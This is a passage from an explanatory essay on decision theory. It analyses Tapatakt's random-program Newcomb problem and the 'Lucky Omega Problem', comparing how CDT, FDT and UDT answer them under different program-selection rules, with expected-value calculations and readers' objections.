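
1. The question to settle is whether my algorithm pays.
2. If it does, the predictor rescues me and I pay, for a total of 999.
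3. If it does not, the predictor leaves me where I am, for a total of 0.
4. So I pay.

A CDT traveller who is already safe would keep the money, because paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened. An FDT traveller would pay, because the traveller's algorithm also determined the forecast.

This does not mean that the person who pays has changed the past. In *Notes on can you control the past*, Soares (2022) writes that the box in Newcomb's problem is full because the algorithm one-boxes. He thinks it would be odd to credit the person standing in front of the boxes, who is not the instance the predictor examined.

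In the random-program game, a program that sees two equal numbers can infer that its function has determined what is in the box. If b is a different program, returning "take 1 box" gives b an extra $1,000,000. If b is the same program, both runs return the same answer, so b gains $999,000 by getting $1,000,000 instead of $1,000. FDT recommends one-boxing in either case, so the program doesn't need to estimate the probability that it is b.

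Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the function returns a whole policy instead of a single act. This version still recommends one-boxing, although judging the response to every input at once might seem to favor the programmer's view. Before the draw, there is a 1/N chance that a and b will be the same program, in which case a policy of one-boxing on equal numbers earns $999,000 more. The policy is therefore better by $999,000/N, whereas the programmer calculates that it is worse by $1,000/N.

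The programmer imagines submitting a different program while every program in the set behaves as before. FDT does not allow this, because an FDT player can't imagine running a different function while every prediction stays the same, as Yudkowsky and Soares explain in a passage quoted in the blog post *Contaminated Worlds Theory*.

The two-boxer clearly shows FDT's difficulty with logical impossibilities, because its code may be a single instruction to take two boxes. One of Tapatakt's readers joked that the two-boxer would have to change logic itself, which the programmer cannot do.

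The game also makes it harder to defend FDT by its results. According to the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, the intuition behind FDT is that how rational a pattern of behaviour is depends on how good it is for the agent. By this standard, one-boxing is rational in Newcomb's problem because one-boxers get rich. But in the random-program game, programs that always take both boxes earn more on average. A defender of FDT can answer that among paid programs that see equal numbers, the one-boxers get a thousand times as much. Both comparisons are correct, so anyone who appeals to results has to specify which programs they are comparing.

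### Allowing for the chance of being the drawn program

A CDT player can reach the same verdict by calculating how likely it is to be filling the box. In every game, the predictor runs one program on two equal numbers to decide what goes into the box. The paid program receives equal numbers in only one game in N. So among the runs that receive equal numbers, N fill a box for every one that collects money. A program with no other clue about its position should have a credence of N/(N + 1) that it is filling the box. A program that knew it was the one submitted would need to count differently.

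The expected advantage of one-boxing under CDT is

N/(N + 1) × $1,000,000 − 1/(N + 1) × $1,000.

With two programs, this is about $666,333. With a thousand it is $999,000, and it approaches $1,000,000 as the set grows. So this argument for one-boxing gets stronger with more programs, while the programmer's reason for preferring the two-boxer shrinks towards nothing.

The argument does not need Tapatakt's stipulation that the program cares about b, whichever program b is, even though most of this advantage comes from games in which a different program collects the money. Suppose the program cares only about money that it receives itself, in whichever run. It then gains nothing by filling the box for a different program. But whenever the predictor draws the paid program, that program runs twice on equal numbers, once to fill the box and once to collect. The program is equally likely to be in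 either run, and one-boxing gains $1,000,000 in the run that fills the box and loses $1,000 in the run that collects. It should still take one box, though the expected advantage is much smaller.

One reader suspected that the case for two-boxing rests on wanting to score better than other programs. A program with that goal should take both boxes when it sees equal numbers, because one-boxing would almost always give a million dollars to a rival. Tapatakt replied that this was not the intended goal. The programmer's calculation does not depend on it either, since the two-boxer is expected to earn more dollars regardless of what other programs earn.

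### The Lucky Omega Problem

Tapatakt later published *Lucky Omega Problem* as a better version, with a prisoner's dilemma in place of the boxes. A programmer has answered about three million of the predictor's decision problems by writing a new program for each. Tired of this, the programmer writes a single general-purpose agent that works out what would be best for the programmer. From then on, the programmer pastes each new problem statement into the agent's code and submits it.

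In the newest problem, the predictor randomly draws a program X from all the programs up to a certain length. It gives the submitted program the input "YES" if X has the same source code and "NO" otherwise, but it always gives X the input "YES". Each program can then cooperate or not, and the predictor cuts off any program that takes too long. Because the input is a single word, no program has to read an enormous number before choosing.

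Only the programmer gains anything from the result. Write L, M and H for a low, a middling and a high payoff, all greater than zero:

| | X cooperates | X does not cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| The submitted program cooperates | M | 0 |
| The submitted program does not cooperate | H | L |

The payoffs are ordered as in Newcomb's problem, with X cooperating corresponding to a full box and the submitted program refusing to cooperate corresponding to taking the extra $1,000. The only difference is that the extra $1,000 is the same whether the box is full or empty, while the reward for refusing to cooperate can depend on what X does, since it is H − M if X cooperates and L if X does not.

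Now the agent receives the input "YES". Either the predictor drew the program that the programmer submitted, which is extremely unlikely, or the agent is X and would have seen "YES" anyway.

Without some further conditions, the agent would have stranger doubts than this. It might be running inside a larger program that waits for its decision and then does the opposite. It would also have to wonder whether it knew the rules. The agent has learned them from the text in its own code, and if it is X, the predictor drew that code at random, so the text could describe a game that nobody is playing. Tapatakt makes four changes to remove these doubts:

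- The programming language has a function that returns the source code of the program that calls it. The agent can use this to read its own code.
- The predictor's draw strongly favours simpler programs. A program that contains the whole agent, plus instructions to reverse its answer, is longer than the agent and so much less likely to come up.
- The programmer makes the agent's code as compact as possible. Otherwise a shorter program might be able to generate the agent and run it.
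- The agent values the programmer's payoff only if the problem it faces is the one described in its code. If the description is false, nothing the agent does makes any difference to what it values, so it can reason as though the description is true.

With the second change, programs no longer have equal chances of being drawn, but the programmer's calculation barely changes. Compare a program that cooperates only on "YES" with one that never cooperates. They do equally well unless X is the conditional cooperator. If it is, the conditional cooperator is matched with itself and earns M, while the program that never cooperates receives "NO" and earns H. Submitting the program that never cooperates therefore earns more on average, by H − M times the probability of drawing the conditional cooperator. If all N programs were equally likely, this would be (H − M)/N, which matches the $1,000/N in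 the game with boxes.

The three arguments split the same way as before. A CDT agent that recognizes it might be X will cooperate. If X matches the submitted program with probability w, the agent can count runs to get a credence of 1/(1 + w) that it is X, which is close to one when w is small. An FDT agent also cooperates, because its function determines what X does and may also determine what the submitted program does. It would prefer the submitted program not to cooperate, but that matters less to it than what X does. A UDT agent does what the best program in its place would do, and that program never cooperates.

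Tapatakt adds another argument for cooperating. Many programs in the set may make decisions the same way as the agent without sharing its exact code, and the agent's reasoning would then be logically tied to theirs. If this way of deciding leads to cooperation on "YES", all of them will cooperate when the predictor draws them as X. The submitted agent usually sees "NO" in these games, so it refuses to cooperate and earns H for the programmer instead of L. This argument supports cooperating on "YES" even if one judges the outcome before the draw, as UDT does.

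Everyone who accepts one of the arguments for cooperating would still agree that the programmer should have submitted a program that never cooperates. Tapatakt sees two ways to respond and finds both weird.

One response is that the agent should cooperate. A trivial program can then earn more than a perfect reasoner, even though nobody set out to predict the reasoner. This is a bigger problem for the reasoner than the usual complaint that one-boxers get rich, because a two-boxer can normally blame its poverty on a predictor that rewards one-boxers. Here the predictor is exactly as likely to draw the agent's code whether or not the programmer submits it.

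The other is to say that the agent should refuse. A decision can then be logically tied to something that affects the payoff without the tie being a reason for the agent to decide differently. Tapatakt suggests that a prediction may matter only if it and the player's behaviour have a common cause. Neal's copy meets this condition because the predictor builds it from a scan of the player, but a matching program drawn at random does not. One reader was content with this answer and did not see what was weird about it.

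Tapatakt also notices that the disagreement between CDT and UDT seems to contradict the result that the best policy in advance is always self-confirming for a CDT player that uses thirding. Tapatakt suspects that there is no real contradiction because the game fails to meet one of the result's assumptions.

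## How the paid program is selected

The random-program game specifies how the predictor draws program a, which fills the box. Working out what a running program should do also requires knowing how program b, which gets the money, was chosen. A reader of *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* argued that "every method for selecting a box-chooser is a different problem". The selection rule affects the probability that a program seeing two equal numbers is the one filling the box, and some rules also affect whether that program should take one box.

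### Counting runs under different rules

The reader did not work out any credences, but thirding makes this fairly easy. Let s be the probability that a particular program is the paid one. The predictor draws that program with probability 1/N regardless of who gets the money, so it fills a box 1/N times per game on average. It collects money after seeing equal numbers only if it is both the drawn program and the paid one, which has probability s/N. Its credence that it is filling the box is therefore

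(1/N) / (1/N + s/N) = 1/(1 + s).

If the program knows that the programmer submitted it, s is 1 and the odds are even that it is filling the box, as with Neal's copy. CDT then gives one-boxing an advantage of $499,500. If somebody draws the paid program at random from the same N programs, s is 1/N and the odds are N to 1 that the program is filling the box, the same as for a program with no information about its position. CDT recommends one-boxing for every value of s, because the program is always at least as likely to be filling the box as collecting the money.

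The reader also considered a rule under which the predictor plays the game N times, once for every program. Suppose it makes a new draw each time. A given program is then drawn as the paid one in one game on average, and in that game it has a 1/N chance of seeing equal numbers. The odds are again N to 1.

If the predictor instead makes one draw and uses the answer to fill all N boxes, the odds are even, but a program that fills the boxes controls N million dollars instead of one million. CDT multiplies each credence by the amount at stake, so the two choices compare as they would with N to 1 odds and a single box.

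These figures assume that the program wants b to be paid, whichever program b is. The reader thought one-boxing was better only "by a ridiculously small margin", presumably because they counted only what the program itself receives. A program that one-boxes on equal numbers gains $999,000 in its one paid game if the predictor draws it, or $999,000/N on average.

Knowing the selection rule can also change the advice in the prisoner's dilemma version of the game. In *Lucky Omega Problem*, a CDT agent that sees "YES" concludes that it is almost certainly X. This is right for a run that does not know its own code. But the agent can read its code, and the predictor was very unlikely to draw that code as X. If the agent is also sure that the programmer submitted it, it sees "YES" only when the predictor has drawn its code as X, and then both of its runs see "YES", so the odds that it is X are even.

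An agent that is almost certainly X should always cooperate. If it is equally likely to be X or the submitted program, it should always cooperate only if the high payoff H is no more than twice the middling payoff M. Suppose, at these even odds, L is 1, M is 2 and H is 5. If the agent expects its other run to cooperate, cooperating gains 2 if it is X and loses 3 if it is the submitted program, so refusing is better on average. If its two runs can randomise independently, the best policy is to cooperate three times in four. This yields an average of 2.125 when the programs match, compared with 2 for always cooperating.

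### A penalty for one-boxing

Under the reader's last rule, a program that one-boxes when the numbers are equal is slightly less likely to be run as the paid program. The reader thought even a very small penalty would make two-boxing the better choice, and gave the critical size as 1,000 divided by the number of programs.

To check this, suppose that the selector normally runs every program once as the paid program, but leaves out a one-boxer with probability d. The program cares only about its own money. Let V be the expected payment to a two-boxer when the selector runs it. A one-boxer expects V + $999,000/N when it runs, so one-boxing is better if

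(1 − d) × (V + $999,000/N) > V,

which simplifies to d < $999,000 / (N × V + $999,000).

The threshold depends on how often the other programs fill the box:

| How often other programs fill the box | V | Penalty that reverses the answer, for large N |
|---|---|---|
| Almost never | $1,000 | about 999/N |
| Half the time | $501,000 | about 2/N |
| Almost always | $1,001,000 | about 1/N |

The reader's figure of 1,000/N is almost exactly right if the box is nearly always empty. Otherwise, a much smaller penalty is enough to favour two-boxing, because a program that misses its turn gives up a good chance of a million dollars. Any penalty above 1,000/N therefore favours two-boxing whatever the other programs do.

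The penalty hardly affects the program's credence that it is filling the box, but it changes the answer because selection now depends on what the program would do. This makes the selector a second predictor that favours two-boxers.

CDT's recommendation also depends on how the selector finds out what a program would do. If the selector reads the code without running it, it has already applied the penalty by the time the program runs, so CDT ignores the penalty and still recommends one-boxing. If the selector tests each program by running it on two equal numbers, the program may be in the test. One-boxing then costs about d × V in the test and gains $999,000/N on average in the program's own game, so CDT switches to two-boxing at about the threshold above.

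The reversal also depends on the program's goal. If a program wants b to be paid, whichever program b is, then by one-boxing it fills one box on average over the N games, which adds about a million dollars to the total. If half the other programs one-box, losing its own turn costs only about $501,000, so it would one-box even if that were certain to lose it the turn.

### What the choice changes

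The programmer and the running program can disagree even when they both know the selection rule. Another reader of *Weird Random Newcomb Problem* came close to explaining why by asking whether the puzzle was about how b should behave when the numbers are equal or how somebody should write b. A program that answers equal numbers differently is a different program with its own number, so a programmer who already knows that b's number will be x has no choice left about how to write b. Tapatakt replied that the programmer does not know the numbering.

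This avoids the technical problem, but the reader's distinction still matters. "Taking one box instead of two" can mean changing three different things:

| What changes | Does the drawn program's answer change too? | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Which program the programmer submits | No | −$1,000/N before the draw |
| What the submitted program outputs wherever it runs | Yes, if the predictor draws that program | $999,000/N before the draw |
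| What this one run outputs | Yes, if this run is filling the box | $499,500 after seeing equal numbers, at even odds |

Only the change of submission favours two-boxing. If the programmer submits a two-boxer instead of a one-boxer, both programs stay in the set and the predictor's chance of drawing each is unchanged. The switch also changes which draw produces a match. A one-boxer sees equal numbers when the predictor has drawn the one-boxer, so its box is full, while a two-boxer sees them when the predictor has drawn the two-boxer, so its box is empty.

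The programmer chooses which program to submit before it runs, so the running program does not make that choice. The program gives the same answer to equal numbers whether the predictor or the programmer picked it.

The reader who introduced the "evil twin" argues that a program has no control over the draw, because its twin is just as likely to be drawn and cancels any effect the program has. Changing the program to treat its evil twin differently does not help, because the new program also has an evil twin.

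Whether this is right depends on how the twin works. If the twin has the opposite answer written into its code, it gives that answer whatever the original program does, and nothing cancels. But a twin might run the original program and reverse the result. If the predictor is equally likely to draw the submitted program or a twin of this kind, one-boxing gains the submitted program $999,000 when the predictor draws it and loses $1,001,000 when the predictor draws the twin. The expected advantage of one-boxing is then −$1,000/N, which matches the programmer's figure.

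So a reversing twin can make two-boxing the right choice for the running program as well. *Lucky Omega Problem* largely removes this possibility by making the draw favour simpler programs. In the game with boxes, one-boxing would be better as long as the twin was less than 99.9% as likely to be drawn as the program itself.

### Testing the theorem

According to the theorem, the policy that is best in advance should be self-confirming for CDT with thirding. Tapatakt noticed an apparent conflict with this, since submitting a two-boxer seems best in advance, but a CDT program that sees equal numbers takes one box.

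One possible explanation is that the two sides are comparing different things, though this reasoning is unpublished and needs checking. Cooper and colleagues judge a policy by supposing that the player follows it and letting everything that depends on the policy change too. If the predictor may draw the player's own program, a change of policy also changes the drawn program's answer. The change is to what the program outputs wherever it runs, rather than to which program is submitted.

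The theorem's formula can then be applied to the game directly. Suppose that the program knows it is the submitted one, and let p be its probability of one-boxing on equal numbers. The predictor draws it with probability 1/N, and in that case the expected payment is

p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000.

In all other games, p makes no difference. The expected payment, calculated before the game, therefore rises by $999,000/N as p goes from 0 to 1, so the best policy is to one-box. On average, the program runs on equal numbers 2/N times per game, and under CDT, one-boxing is better by $499,500 each time. The product is $999,000/N, which agrees with the theorem.

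The result is the same if somebody draws the paid program at random. The expected number of runs on equal numbers is then 1/N + 1/N². Multiplying this by CDT's advantage at N to 1 odds gives $1,000,000/N − $1,000/N², which is also the advantage of one-boxing in advance. With two programs, both calculations come to $499,750.

One can treat the programmer's decision as a separate problem. The decision determines what b does but does not change any program the predictor might draw, so the programmer has no reason to think it also affects whether the box is filled. Two-boxing is the best policy for this problem and is self-confirming, so the theorem holds here too. The contradiction appears only if one combines the best policy from the programmer's problem with the credences from the running program's problem.

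On this account, Tapatakt was partly right to guess that the game breaks one of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that when the player's policy changes, every exact copy of the player changes too. But when the programmer replaces a one-boxer with a two-boxer, the predictor can still draw the unchanged one-boxer that was an exact copy of the old submission.

Under both CDT and EDT, the programmer should submit a two-boxer. The trouble here therefore does not come from the two theories disagreeing about which policy is best in advance, which Cooper and colleagues warn can happen.

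### Whether to update on the match

The reader who raised the evil twin thinks the puzzle comes from mixing probabilities from before and after the program learns that the numbers match. Before the draw, the predictor's choice of program has nothing to do with the submission, but given a match, the predictor has in effect predicted the submitted program perfectly. In a comment on *Lucky Omega Problem*, the reader says that the programmer wants to submit an agent that cooperates conditional on a "YES", but one that refuses without that condition. These two preferences are consistent, and the reader sees nothing else to explain.

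This is a fair description of the programmer's position. But if only one given program's output changes, one-boxing is better both before and after learning of the match. Its advantage is $999,000/N before the draw and $999,000 afterwards.

*Towards a New Decision Theory*, the forum post that introduced UDT, makes the more general point that a player who receives an input can ignore the possible worlds in which its output makes no difference. It does not need to set the probability of some worlds to zero and rescale the rest. In the random-program game, the worlds it can ignore are the games in which the program never sees equal numbers.

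The same post models the world as a program that runs the player's algorithm as a subroutine. If the algorithm's output changes, it changes everywhere the world runs the algorithm, including in the predictor's test of a. UDT would then seem to recommend one-boxing here, although Tapatakt thinks UDT recommends what the programmer would choose.

A reader of the earlier post preferred a later version, UDT1.1, in which the player finds the best response to every possible pair of numbers before looking at its own pair. The result still depends on whose responses these are. If they also belong to the drawn program, the best set of responses is to take one box on equal numbers and two boxes otherwise, but if they belong only to b, it is always to take two.

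So declining to update is not enough to justify two-boxing. The programmer's preference reverses because, given a match, the drawn program is whichever one the programmer submitted, which means that imagining a different submission involves imagining a different draw.

In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, updating can reverse the advice for the same program. If the prize after tails is large enough, a policy of paying after heads has positive expected value before the toss. But a player that is certain it is not a copy and that the coin landed heads can only lose by paying.

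The evil-twin reader does not think there is a correct answer to whether an agent should update. An agent that has just come into existence has never been unsure whether it would see "YES", so choosing from the viewpoint of someone who was unsure may seem artificial. On the other hand, the programmer built the agent for a purpose, and would have made it refuse if they had thought of this case. The reader leans towards updating, since the programmer could have submitted something simpler.

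The same reader gave a less uniform answer about counterfactual mugging. The reader would not pay if the "coin" were a fact as obvious as 1 + 1 = 2, but probably would if it were a sufficiently difficult mathematical statement. The reader identifies strongly with the person who did not know the answer a moment earlier.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), a paper on games in which players forget what they have already done, argues that an AI agent or a team should take the earlier viewpoint. On this view, the player judges a change of action by its effect on the payoff expected before the game began, rather than by the gain calculated from its current situation onwards, even if it controls only its present action. This also avoids assigning credences to positions that the player never reaches under its policy.

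For a single run in the random-program game, the two viewpoints agree. Filling the box has probability 1/N, and one-boxing gains $1,000,000 in that case. Collecting the money after a match also has probability 1/N, and one-boxing then loses $1,000. The earlier viewpoint therefore favours one-boxing by $999,000/N, just as it does when the program's output changes everywhere.

### Whether the puzzle matters

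Other readers were not puzzled, including the one who was content with UDT's answer in *Lucky Omega Problem*. The evil-twin reader first reacted to the earlier post in a similar way, reasoning that a predictor that picks programs at random is not a predictor, so one should clearly take both boxes.

Neal's "impersonal Newcomb problem" supports this reaction. The predictor makes the same forecast for everybody and fills every box if more than half of a population would one-box. Players know only that the proportion of one-boxers is, say, either 80% or 20%. If a player thinks the two are equally likely and regards itself as typical, its own choice matches the majority's with probability 0.8, so EDT recommends one-boxing. Yet all the boxes have the same contents, so the two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers, even though the one-boxers expect to end up richer.

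A programmer in the random-program game is in a similar position, because the predictor's draw does not depend on the submission. The readers are right about the programmer's decision, and Tapatakt agrees with them. However, a program that sees two equal numbers has a second run that settles what goes in the box, which a player in Neal's case never has. The program's answer follows from the programmer's only if one also assumes that a program should do whatever the best submission would have done in its place. Tapatakt finds it strange that the argument from commitments disagrees here with the arguments from shared functions and possible copies, because it usually agrees with them.

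The reader who complained about the tiny stakes also wanted a version without the program numbers, which seemed irrelevant, and expected a real puzzle to have a more compelling example. *Lucky Omega Problem* meets part of this request by replacing the numbers with a single word. The stakes are small only before the draw. Once a program sees equal numbers, its two possible answers differ by $999,000 if it is the submitted program, however large the set is.

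The complaint is stronger against a program that cares only about its own money and judges its answer before the draw. With a trillion programs, one-boxing gains it less than a ten-thousandth of a cent on average. A selection penalty of one in a billion would reverse the answer, and the program would have to know very well how the selector chooses to rule out such a penalty.
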